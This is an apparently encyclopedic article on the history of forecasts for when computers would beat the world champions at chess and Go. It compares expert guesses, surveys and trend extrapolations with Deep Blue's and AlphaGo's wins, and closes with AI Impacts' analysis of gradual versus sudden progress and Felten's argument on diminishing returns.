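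The Association for Computing Machinery held a panel discussion on the question in 1984. Tony Marsland, one of the panellists, described it in a chapter of the book that opens with Thompson's *Preface* (1990). Newborn again said five years. Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt, who both wrote leading programs, said about the end of the century, and Thompson said it was inevitable eventually. Marsland said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known". He also recalled a general sense that a realistic challenge would come in the first quarter of the 21st century. The MIT professor Edward Fredkin had already offered a $100,000 prize for the first program to become world champion.

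In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. In a 1989 interview translated in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*, Kasparov still called the idea of a computer champion ridiculous and said that no machine would ever beat him. Berliner predicted after Larsen's defeat that Deep Thought's successor would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. Rocks, who reported this prediction, observed that the programmers' forecasts had always been wildly optimistic, but that every chess writer who said "never" had eventually been wrong too.

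### The Edmonton survey and later guesses

The best survey dates from the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, where the organisers asked 43 computer scientists and strong chess players when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Levy and Newborn printed the answers in a 1991 book, and a participant summarised them in a Usenet discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993). The average, leaving out those who said never, was 2005, and the median was about 2000. Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Thought team said 1994, the chess master Larry Kaufman 1995, Hyatt 2000 and Levy 2014. David Cahlander said never.

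The median forecast was only three years late, but the average was eight years late because a few people gave distant dates. If the average had included the people who said "never", it would have had no finite value, so the median is a better summary of this kind of forecast.

It was unclear whether "defeat" in the question meant one game or a match. Hyatt, who had taken part, believed it meant a match, but several people in the 1993 discussion gave separate answers for each. Two of them guessed 1996 for a single game, and Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996. They were much further off about a match. One guessed 2020, and the other said never, reasoning that no champion would agree to play once the machines were clearly getting stronger.

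Seven people in that discussion predicted when the champion would lose, or said never, and their median answer was 2008. They were a small group of volunteers, but their answers were on the whole later than those of 1989, even though four years had passed and the champion's actual defeat was only four years away. Hyatt had moved his forecast from 2000 to between 2010 and 2020. He explained that his program could not evaluate an isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawns in its way and no friendly pawns to support it. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and the program could not search far enough ahead to tell which would happen.

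Chinook's author, Jonathan Schaeffer, made a similar argument in 1991 as a panellist in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991). He believed the usual methods would not be enough to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He wrote that it was still easy to set up a position that a program would not understand even if it ran a thousand times faster. Marsland predicted on the same panel that the champion would lose an informal game within ten years and a 12-game match within 25.

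Programs did have both weaknesses, but they could win matches despite them. Levy had already learned this in 1989. In his first game against Deep Thought, he reached a very good position by his usual methods but still lost, because the program "could just see too much". Hyatt and Schaeffer knew the programs' weaknesses better than almost anyone, and this may have made their forecasts worse.

According to AGIRecord's *kurzweil-1990*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* that a computer would defeat the champion by 1998, which was close to the right date. Several of his other forecasts from that time, such as real-time translation of telephone calls, did not come true on schedule, according to the same page, so his success with chess is weak evidence that he had a reliable method.

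### From faster computers to rating points

The Deep Thought team had a method that anyone could check. Hsu and colleagues started from the rule that each extra ply was worth about 200 rating points. Each ply also meant searching 6 times as many positions, so

extra plies = log(speed-up) / log(6)

Doubling the speed therefore gives 0.39 of a ply, or about 77 points. The team planned a machine with 1,000 special-purpose chips that would be at least 1,000 times faster than Deep Thought. That speedup gives 3.9 plies, or about 770 points. Deep Thought had performed at slightly above 2600 since reaching its full speed, so its successor would be rated near 3400.

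In October 1990 Hsu and colleagues forecast that their planned machine would have a rating of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record. With that lead, it would score 5.7 points out of 6. They expected it to play its first game in 1992 and thought it might beat the champion as soon as that year. Kasparov told them that a machine searching a billion positions per second might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He thought the best players could prepare to exploit a machine's special weaknesses.

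The machine took longer to build and was slower than planned. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997, when it examined about 200 million positions per second. This was 267 times Deep Thought's speed, enough to search 3.1 plies deeper. By the same rule, its rating should have been about 3220 and it should have scored 5.2 points out of 6, but it scored 3½. That score corresponds to a rating 58 points above Kasparov's, or about 2960 on a scale where Kasparov is 2900. This is some 260 points below the forecast for Deep Blue's actual speed.

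Luck could explain part of this difference, because six games are a poor measure of strength. But there was already evidence that extra speed helped less at high ratings. Robinson (1995), discussing the prospects of a much faster chess machine, noted that programmers understood well how speed affected strength only for ratings below 2500. A rough extrapolation of Thompson's experiments suggested that above this level, doubling the speed added about 40 points. The table applies both rates to a starting rating of 2600.

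| Machine | Speed compared with Deep Thought | Rating at 200 points per ply | Rating at 40 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned in 1990 | 1,000 times | 3370 | 3000 |
| Deep Blue in 1997 | 267 times | 3220 | 2920 |

The lower rate puts Deep Blue almost level with Kasparov, which fits the match much better. The fit is partly luck, because the result of one more game could have moved Deep Blue's performance by more than 100 points. But a lower rate is plausible. Programs had gained their 200 points per ply mostly by seeing short-term tricks that weaker opponents missed, and Rocks had pointed out in 1989 that tactics decide fewer games as players get stronger. Robinson warned that the best players' deep positional play might stop a fast machine, and reminded readers of the overconfident computer scientists who had lost their bets to Levy.

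The predicted date was five years early, probably more because of hardware delays than because the predicted strength was too high. Even at the lower rate, a machine 1,000 times faster than Deep Thought would have been about 100 points ahead of Kasparov, and so the favourite in a match. If IBM had finished it in 1992, the date might well have been right. Hsu and colleagues had left a margin of 500 points for errors about chess, but almost no time for delays in designing and building the hardware.

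### Levy's line and Levy's guess

Levy used a simpler method that required no knowledge of future computers. In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986), he collected programs' performance ratings from events against people, plotted them by year, fitted a straight line and extended it to the world champion's level.

Accounts differ on the date Levy predicted. He said in his oral history that the line gave 1997 as the year of the first match win, and he repeated this in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, published shortly before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. But according to the 1993 Usenet discussion, which cites Levy and Newborn's 1991 book, his graph of ratings from 1967 to 1985 pointed to 1994. The 1993 account deserves more weight because it was written before anyone knew the answer. The two accounts could both be right if the line reached the champion's rating in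 1994 and Levy allowed a few more years for a match. Either way, he made the forecast more than ten years in advance and was off by at most three years.

He did not believe the forecast himself. In the Edmonton survey three years later, his personal guess was 2014, which was 17 years too late and, if his graph gave 1994, about 20 years later than the graph. He also did not expect Deep Blue to win in 1997. He explained in 2005 that he had spent many years hearing people predict faster progress than actually occurred, and that he "just didn't think they could make the necessary leap forward" in a year and a quarter.

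Levy's doubts about the rematch were more reasonable than his guess of 2014. He judged that Deep Blue had played 150 to 200 points below Kasparov in 1996. Programs had been gaining nearly 60 points a year, so the trend would have closed only about 70 points of that gap by May 1997. Even after the match, Levy thought Kasparov was still slightly stronger. But the milestone was a match win, and a slightly weaker player can win a six-game match. The first win is therefore likely to come somewhat before the machine is as strong as the champion, especially if the two sides play more than once.

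After the match, Levy reviewed two decades of predictions to see how close each had come. He compared them with two extrapolations, one based on positions examined per second and the other on rating points gained per year. The Deep Thought team's forecast and his own 1986 article had used these methods.

### Trend lines against judgment

The table compares the main dated forecasts with the result.

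| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| 1981 | Thompson | 2006 to 2011 | 9 to 14 years late |
| 1984 | Newborn | 1989 | 8 years early |
| 1984 | Scherzer and Hyatt | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| 1986 | Levy's trend line | 1994 or 1997 | At most 3 years early |
| 1989 | Berliner | By early 1992 | 5 years early |
| 1989 | Edmonton survey, median | About 2000 | 3 years late |
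| 1989 | Hsu, in the same survey | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Levy, in the same survey | 2014 | 17 years late |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | By 1998 | Correct |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

Levy's line did better than most of the individual guesses, including his own. That could be luck, so the next table shows whether other people would have got similar dates from the ratings. Each date comes from drawing a straight line from an early rating to a later one and extending it to 2900, the level at which Hsu and colleagues put Kasparov. For example, programs went from about 1400 in 1970 to 2200 in 1983, or 62 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 700 points would take another 11 years, which gives 1994.

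| Latest rating available | Line starting from 1400 in 1970 | Line starting from MacHack's 1500 in 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 in 1979 | 1993 | 2001 |
| 2200 in 1983 | 1994 | 1999 |
| 2552 in 1990 | 1996 | 1998 |

All six dates are within about four years of 1997, and they get closer as more ratings become available. Changing the target by 50 points moves each date by only about a year. Anyone who followed the ratings could have made these forecasts by extending a straight line through them. The line from 1970 to 1983 also reaches 2510, Levy's strength on the American scale, in 1988. He lost to Deep Thought at the end of 1989.

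This is good evidence for trend extrapolation in chess, but it has limits. Ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than twenty years because programmers kept getting faster computers and each doubling of speed added a similar number of points. Nobody could be sure in 1983 that this would continue, and Thompson had given a sensible reason to think it would not. A forecast from the trend also depended on somebody paying for the machine and the champion agreeing to play. IBM became interested only after programs had beaten grandmasters, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, and Kasparov happened to be enthusiastic about computer chess.

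The evidence against forecasting by judgment is also weaker than the worst guesses suggest. The median forecast in the Edmonton survey was about as accurate as the trend lines. Many respondents knew the ratings well, so the median was probably not independent of the trend. The largest errors came from individuals who disregarded the trend, either because they knew of a weakness that programs had not overcome or because earlier forecasts had disappointed them.

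Simon could not have used any of these methods in 1957, because no program could yet play the full game. Computers were getting faster, but until the 1970s nobody knew how many rating points the extra speed would add. MacHack earned the first tournament rating in 1967, the year Simon's ten-year forecast ran out. Even then, a forecaster had to wait for more results. The best programs of 1970 were rated about 1400, below MacHack's 1500, so a trend line drawn that year would have sloped downward.

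## Forecasts of the Go milestone and why most came out late

Most people who predicted a date for the Go milestone chose one later than March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The most famous forecast was more than 80 years too late. A few seldom-quoted forecasts were within a year or two, and by 2012 the trend in Go programs' ranks suggested a date of about 2017.

### Expectations in 1997

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, told a *New York Times* reporter that it might take a hundred years, "maybe even longer", for a computer to beat the best human players at Go. He noted that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. When the reporter asked him again in 2016, after Lee's defeat, Hut said he had been "way off, clearly", according to the article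 reprinted in the Deccan Herald. He was probably right about how weak the programs of 1997 were, but the date also depended on how fast programs would improve, which he did not estimate.

Another forecast from the same year was much closer. Players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game about future events, put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 at about 60%. Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, reported these odds in August, just after a program had beaten the world Othello champion in six straight games. He took the odds to mean that a computer Go champion was unlikely soon, but the players had correctly favored one before 2020.

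Some Go programmers were optimistic too, at least about reaching a good amateur level. In 1997 Darren Cook asked programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan. According to computer-go.info, a website about Go programs, the researcher John Tromp wondered whether people would give such early dates with $1,000 at stake. Tromp, who played at 1 kyu, the grade just below 1 dan, offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted, and Tromp won the match 4–0 at the end of 2010. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that about a year later, in January 2012, he lost 3–1 to a stronger program, Zen.

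### Ten years by intuition, 32 by calculation

In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, formerly of the Deep Blue team, was planning a student project at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing to test his ideas about Go. He wrote in an article that if they worked, the way would be clear for a "full-scale project to dethrone the best human players" (quoted in Shriver, 2007, *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*). According to *The Mystery of Go*, Hsu expected this to take about ten years, until about 2017. His date was only a year late, although he had backed the wrong search method.

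In August 2008 a program called MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat the professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. Bob Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, then tried to calculate how long it would take to remove the handicap. One of MoGo's programmers had told him that a version with twice the computing power won 63% of its games against the original. Hearn took that to be worth half a stone, so each stone needed two doublings. He allowed two years per doubling, and Kim had said that an eight-stone game would be hard. So

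8 stones × 2 doublings per stone × 2 years per doubling = 32 years

Hearn's calculation gave 2040 for a program as strong as Kim, who was not the world's best player. He found this surprisingly long, since ten years seemed intuitively reasonable to him. He noted that the calculation assumed no improvement in the Monte Carlo method, but guessed that improvements would bring the date forward by only about a decade.

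Another member of the mailing list replied that computers might double in speed every 18 months, which would shorten the wait to 24 years. He also pointed out that MoGo had used only 800 processor cores, while the largest machines had 65,000 or more. By Hearn's rule, moving to such a machine would have gained MoGo at least three stones immediately.

By March 2012 Zen had beaten a top professional, Takemiya Masaki, with a four-stone handicap. Hearn had calculated that a gain of four stones would take 16 years, but it took less than four years. A single win doesn't prove that four stones was the right handicap, but that uncertainty can't explain all of such a large difference. Most of the gain must have come from better programs, which Hearn had left out of his calculation. His intuitive guess of ten years was far more accurate.

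### The trend in 2012

The programmer Hiroshi Yamashita did better by extrapolating from past results, which reflected better programs as well as faster computers. According to Brundage, he predicted in 2011 that Go programs would overtake the best humans in four years. This put the milestone in 2015, which was a year too early.

Anyone could have made a similar calculation in 2012 from Zen's rank on KGS, a public Go server. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* gives its rank as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. One common estimate was that programs had gained about one stone a year over a much longer period. If the best human was a little under five stones ahead of Zen, then

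5 stones / 1 stone per year = 5 years

This gives 2017, only a year after Lee's defeat and the year AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Ke Jie. But both numbers were uncertain.

Zen's gap depends on how amateur and professional grades are compared. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, counts an amateur grade as one stone and a professional grade as a third of a stone, which makes a professional 9-dan equal to an amateur 9-dan. Zen would then have been four stones behind. But ranks on KGS were easier to earn than European ones, though only slightly, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. Readers of the 2012 blog post argued that Zen was about a European 3-dan, and its author came to accept this as reasonable. That rank would have put Zen six stones behind.

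The rate of improvement was even less certain. Zen's ranks rose by four grades in three years, but older figures are unreliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* relays a warning from David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, that programs had no proper ratings before they joined KGS because they rarely entered human tournaments. Computer-go.info puts the best programs of 1997 at about 1 kyu, but GNU Go, a later program that used similar methods, held a rank of only 5 kyu on KGS. Programs had gained nine grades in 15 years, or 0.6 a year, if their true level in 1997 was 5 kyu, but only five grades, or a third of a grade a year, if it was 1 kyu.

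The table starts from mid-2012 and shows the year in which a program would match the best humans under each combination.

| Stones gained per year | 4 stones behind | 5 stones behind | 6 stones behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (Zen's ranks, 2009 to 2012) | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
| 1 (the usual round figure) | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
| 0.6 (from 5 kyu in 1997) | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
| 0.33 (from 1 kyu in 1997) | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 |

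The forecast date depends much less on the size of the gap than on the rate of progress. The upper two rows give dates within two years of the correct one, while the lower two include the slow years before Monte Carlo tree search. A forecaster therefore had to decide whether the faster progress since 2006 would last.

Handicap games suggested that Go programs were improving by about 1.4 stones a year, slightly faster than the program Zen's rise on the KGS server. Programs had beaten professionals with a handicap of nine stones in 2008, seven by 2010, six by 2011 and four in March 2012. But people remember a program's best wins better than its losses, so a list like this overstates how strong programs usually were.

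Many Go players had noticed that programs were improving but didn't expect them to reach the top level. In March 2012 Althöfer, in *Provocative Question*, asked an online forum when professionals would start taking handicaps from programs. One person guessed at least five years. Another thought a program might first beat a professional without a handicap in about ten years. Althöfer said several programmers had told him one or two years earlier that Monte Carlo tree search would soon reach a limit. He had believed them, but was no longer sure.

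### The show of hands at the Turing centenary

In June 2012, the Association for Computing Machinery held a meeting for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. During a panel discussion, somebody asked Ken Thompson, a Turing Award winner, about Go. Thompson recalled a computer chess championship around 1980 where participants had guessed when a machine would beat the world champion. He said that everyone except him had been far too optimistic, and he was very pessimistic about Go.

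The moderator then asked the audience to vote by show of hands, starting with long periods such as 90 years and working down in steps of ten. A fair number of people voted for ten years. When the moderator asked who expected it in less than ten, only one man raised his hand, and the audience laughed. He said he was impressed by what computers could now do in areas such as analysing facial expressions. AlphaGo beat Lee three years and nine months later.

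The voters were a general audience, and nobody recorded how many of the 33 prizewinning computer scientists raised their hands or for which dates, so the vote doesn't show that those scientists got Go badly wrong. Many people didn't vote, perhaps because they expected an even later date or no win at all, or didn't want to guess in public.

The question was also ambiguous. "Ten years" could mean "within ten years" or "about ten years from now". A vote for ten years was right in the first sense but about six years too late in the second. Even a vote for 90 years could have meant only "within 90 years". The votes therefore have no meaningful median. The moderator may also have pushed the answers later by starting with the longest periods.

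Thompson's story probably had a similar effect, but it does not match the record. In what seems to have been the same discussion, the most common guess for chess was around 2000, about three years late. Thompson's own forecast ran to 2011, 14 years late, so the audience was hearing a warning against optimism from someone who had been too pessimistic about chess. The vote is good evidence that an early date for Go sounded silly in that room, but poor evidence of what computer scientists believed.

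### The slowdown before AlphaGo

Go players made good short-term forecasts while progress was steady. In June 2011, half of the 30 voters in a poll in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011) expected a program to hold 6 dan in six months to a year. Zen reached 6 dan in fast games about nine months later. In the next poll, from *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), 22 of 27 voters expected a program to hold 7 dan within two years. They were too early, since Zen reached 7 dan only briefly, in January 2016.

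In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) noted that programs had improved quickly after researchers first applied Monte Carlo methods, but more slowly in the previous few years. Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap, no better than Zen had done in 2012. Schaeffer and his colleagues expected programs to match the best humans "eventually" and gave no date. In March 2015 Crazy Stone, given three handicap stones, lost to the professional Cho Chikun.

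In 2014 a *Wired* reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, when a computer would win without a handicap. Coulom answered "I think maybe ten years", but added that he disliked making predictions. The article, quoted in *The Mystery of Go*, said that even ten years might be too optimistic. Newspapers often repeated Coulom's forecast after AlphaGo's win, usually without his reservation.

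Go players were no more optimistic than Coulom. phillip1882 (2015) asked other forum members to choose a year in the poll *when do you think computers 9 dan?*. Of the 21 people who voted, three chose 2020, eight 2025, six 2030 and four 2035 or later, so the median was 2025. It was unclear from the question whether 9 dan meant an amateur or a professional grade, but the discussion was mostly about matching professionals. Voting closed on 3 October 2015, the month AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in private.

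These late dates had some basis in the data. The best programs had risen only from 5 to 6 dan in fast games between June 2011 and June 2015, and at that rate they would not have reached 9 dan until 2027. But Zen had risen from 1 dan in 2009 to 6 dan in 2015, or 0.83 grades a year, which would have led to 9 dan in early 2019. Brundage doubted that an extrapolation would have given ten years or more at any point. His doubt is right for the trend since 2009, but the trend since 2011 gave twelve years.

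Some researchers gave earlier dates by considering what would happen if somebody spent more on the problem. In early 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work on the poker program Cepheus, how long it would take for a program to become superhuman at Go, and Bowling said five years at most. Alex Champandard, who attended a meeting of game AI experts at about the same time, said the participants generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Brundage reported both opinions only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan, when correct forecasts were easier to remember. But well before that result was announced, he and others had argued publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic.

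By late 2015 there were clearer signs of progress in computer Go. In *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁*, the Japanese researcher Takeshi Ito notes that several papers in 2014 and 2015 had used neural networks to predict strong players' moves with unusual accuracy. He calls them a warning of what was coming, though AlphaGo still exceeded researchers' expectations. Two researchers at Facebook described their own neural-network program that November. MIT Technology Review commented in *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* that humans might soon lose their lead in yet another area.

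### Forecasts after Fan Hui's defeat

DeepMind announced its victory over Fan in January 2016. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, said Go players had expected such a win to take another ten years or so, according to Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave AlphaGo and Lee Sedol each a 50% chance of winning their match in March.

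Jonathan Schaeffer said he would bet on the human against AlphaGo. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy that lacked experience, which had mattered a lot in chess and draughts. He also recalled that machines had begun beating chess grandmasters regularly in 1989 but had needed another eight years to beat the champion. In the same interview, he said it was "quite possible" that AlphaGo would beat the top players within a year or two. His bet was wrong, and people often quote it as an example of how badly experts misjudged Go, but his estimate of the timing was close.

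Brundage instead extrapolated from AlphaGo's Elo ratings, which DeepMind had published for different numbers of graphics processors at two seconds per move. He extended the trend to about five minutes per move and got a rating of roughly 3500, about Lee's level. He also expected DeepMind to have improved the program since October. The day before the match, he wrote that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

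The table compares the main forecasts with Lee's defeat in March 2016. If it used Ke Jie's defeat in 2017 instead, the late forecasts would be off by one year less.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | 2097 or later | At least 81 years late |
| 1997 | Foresight Exchange | 60% chance before 2020 | Favoured the right side |
| 2007 | Hsu | About 2017 | 1 year late |
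| 2008 | Hearn, by calculation | 2040 | 24 years late |
| 2008 | Hearn, by intuition | 2018 | 2 years late |
| 2011 | Yamashita | 2015 | 1 year early |
| 2014 | Coulom | Perhaps 2024 | 8 years late |
| 2015 | Bowling | 2020 at the latest | Correct |
| 2015 | Go players' poll, median | 2025 | 9 years late |
| 2016 | Schaeffer | Possibly 2017 or 2018 | 1 to 2 years late |

The most common forecast by far was ten years. Hsu gave it in 2007, Hearn found it reasonable in 2008, and a player in the *Computers reach 5d on KGS* discussion guessed "maybe 10 years" in 2011. Coulom still gave it in 2014, and it was the median in the 2015 poll. The forecast was nearly right in 2007 but became less accurate because people kept repeating it as the date approached. The slowdown after 2012 justified pushing the predicted date back somewhat, but the usual forecast had hardly changed between 2008 and 2012,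 when programs closed about half the gap to the professionals.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found a similar pattern in forecasts of human-level AI. They studied 95 predictions made since 1950. About a third of the experts' predictions put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They suggest that experts and non-experts may arrive at their dates in similar ways, without much help from expert knowledge.

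### Why the forecasts were late

One explanation for the late forecasts is that researchers overcorrected for earlier mistakes. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) found that most AI researchers had become wary of optimistic forecasts by the mid-1970s. In 1984, during a commercial boom, senior researchers warned of an "AI winter" if expectations rose too high. Thompson's story at the Turing centenary had the same message.

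The lesson was partly based on a false memory. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, reports that a 1972 survey of computer scientists gave a median of 50 years until human-level AI, longer than the median in almost all later surveys. She notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys, and that people remember the statements. Overcorrection probably affected the 2012 vote, but it does not explain why the forecasts of Go players with no career in AI were about as late as Coulom's, or why some programmers were optimistic in 1997, soon after computers had taken forty years to win at chess.

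Many people also judged how hard Go would be for machines by how it felt to play. The reporter who interviewed Hut wrote in 1997 that a decent program would need the kind of intuitive knowledge characteristic of human intelligence. In Althöfer's discussion, one player argued that Monte Carlo programs did not really "understand" Go, and that reaching solid professional strength would require a new approach because nobody had developed a good evaluation function. Another replied that a program doesn't need to understand the game as long as it picks the best moves.

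The first player was right about the evaluation function, since AlphaGo's value network supplied one. Fotland was also right when he said in 2002 that a strong program would have to learn from its own mistakes, and that nobody yet knew how to make one do so (fireproof, *15 years ago*). Experience of the game helped people identify what was missing, but they wrongly assumed that something nobody knew how to build would take a long time.

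Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind, which is progress that needs only sustained work, and insight, which is progress that needs new ideas. They think people can predict grind fairly well, but that forecasts of insight need much wider margins of error. Hearn's calculation covered only grind, but Go also needed insight. In the 2015 poll discussion, one player did suggest the missing idea of letting a neural network propose moves and having Monte Carlo tree search choose among them, which is a large part of how AlphaGo works. But he concluded only that it was too early to say when a program would reach professional level.

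Even good forecasts based on past trends assumed that effort would continue as before. Very small teams had built the earlier Go programs, which usually ran on a few dozen processors at most. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, and its largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. A commenter on *The Mystery of Go* had expected a win in about ten years but called it hard to predict because so little money went into Go research. The increase in effort best explains why forecasts made in 2014 and 2015 were too late. The recent trend pointed to the 2020s, and people who considered what a large company could do gave earlier dates. The increase doesn't explain Hut's forecast of a hundred years, since small teams had already closed much of the gap by 2012.

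Social pressure was probably a minor cause of the late forecasts, despite the laughter at the Turing centenary. The voters in the 2015 poll did not have to raise their hands in front of famous colleagues, and their median was still nine years late. Go players were also willing to give early dates, though more so for the next grade than for a win over the champions. Most voters in the 2012 poll expected programs to reach 7 dan sooner than they did.

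Finally, people chose the worst forecasts to quote after they knew the result. Hut's hundred years makes a better story than a 60% chance by 2020, although both date from the same summer. Muehlhauser describes the same pattern in the history of AI, where people often quote Marvin Minsky as promising human-level intelligence in "three to eight years". The quotation comes from a 1970 magazine article that contains many errors, and Minsky denied saying it. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts about Go, and thought the claim that they had all expected a long wait rested on cherry-picked opinions. Selection makes forecasters look worse than they were, but the 2015 poll was late even without it. Selection can also make them look better, because Brundage was looking for forecasts that had come close, and he is the only source here for those of Yamashita and Bowling.

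## Whether machines passed human players suddenly or gradually

A match win happens on a particular day, so it can look sudden even when the progress behind it was slow. Researchers check whether the progress itself was sudden by comparing each advance with the trend before it. By that measure, progress in chess was gradual. Go is harder to classify, and people who expect AI in general to improve very suddenly often cite AlphaGo as evidence.

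### Jumps measured in years

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives. It measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine reaches 800 today, it has added 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts mostly chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps of at least ten years, and it found such jumps in 20 of the 38, but not in chess.

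For chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts took the top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and assumed a straight-line trend. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled only four years of progress at the trend rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years, so its exact size is uncertain.

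Even this jump came from both a faster computer and a new program. The association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one just as Deep Rybka 3 replaced an older version of Rybka at the top of the list. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the time, presumably from the faster computer. Other rating lists, whose hardware did not change, also showed a jump, but it was roughly 120 points smaller.

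The Swedish list leaves out Deep Blue, which ran on special-purpose chips. But trend lines fitted to programs' results against human players reached the champion's level within about four years of 1997, so Deep Blue was not a large jump either.

### From beginner to champion

Progress can be fast even without jumps, so AI Impacts also estimated how long programs took to cross the human range, the span of skill from a beginner to the best human player. The table adds estimates for two other games.

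| Game | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above every human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie, 2017 | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner, between 1956 and 1961 | Chinook's match with Tinsley, 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | AlphaStar's win over MaNa, 2018 | About 21 |
| Limit hold'em | Above average, 1997 | Cepheus, 2015 | 18 |

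The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), and both are uncertain. The starting rating of about 800 comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source. The end date is the year Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list, whose numbers are hard to compare with human ratings. If the period ended with Deep Blue's win instead, it would be 40 years long. By these figures, programs improved at about the same rate before and after passing the champions, gaining 43 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year from then until 2020.

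For Go, AI Impacts had to rely on informed guesses about the early, unrated programs, but the end date is better supported. Three wins over Ke Jie do not prove that AlphaGo was stronger than him, but a version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him. If the older version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the newer one would win more than half. AI Impacts left its figures for Go unchanged in a 2021 revision.

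AI Impacts takes a 1962 win by Samuel's draughts program over Robert Nealey as proof that the program was past beginner level by then. IBM described Nealey as one of the country's foremost players. Schaeffer later found that Nealey's tournament results had never justified that description, though Nealey became champion of Connecticut in 1966. We therefore can't tell from this win how far past beginner level the program was.

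The StarCraft estimate comes from *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), which bases the starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The estimate covers two versions of the game and ends with a win over a strong professional, not the world's best player. For limit hold'em, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* ends with Cepheus, which came very close to perfect play. Polaris, developed in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals, so going from above average to the top human level may have taken closer to ten years than 18.

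Some programs crossed the human range much faster. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs for labelling photographs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. According to Brundage, Atari programs were roughly as good as people only around 2014 and 2015, and by early 2016 their average score was about 600% of the human one. General-purpose models later crossed the human range in programming contests within a few years. These cases are all recent and had far more money and computing power than the early work on chess and draughts, which may explain much of the difference in speed.

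### Elo points or winning odds

The ratings of the best chess programs rose in a nearly straight line, by about 50 Elo points a year, while computing power doubled about every 18 months and algorithms improved at a similar exponential rate. In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten, writing on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, interpreted this as diminishing returns.

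Felten used chess to cast doubt on an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones at an increasing speed. Let I stand for the intelligence of the machines doing the design work. If I rises at a rate proportional to I itself, it grows exponentially. But if design work is like chess, multiplying the input only adds a fixed amount to the output, so

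dI/dt ∝ log I

and I grows roughly like t log t, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design, but he acknowledged that nobody could be sure.

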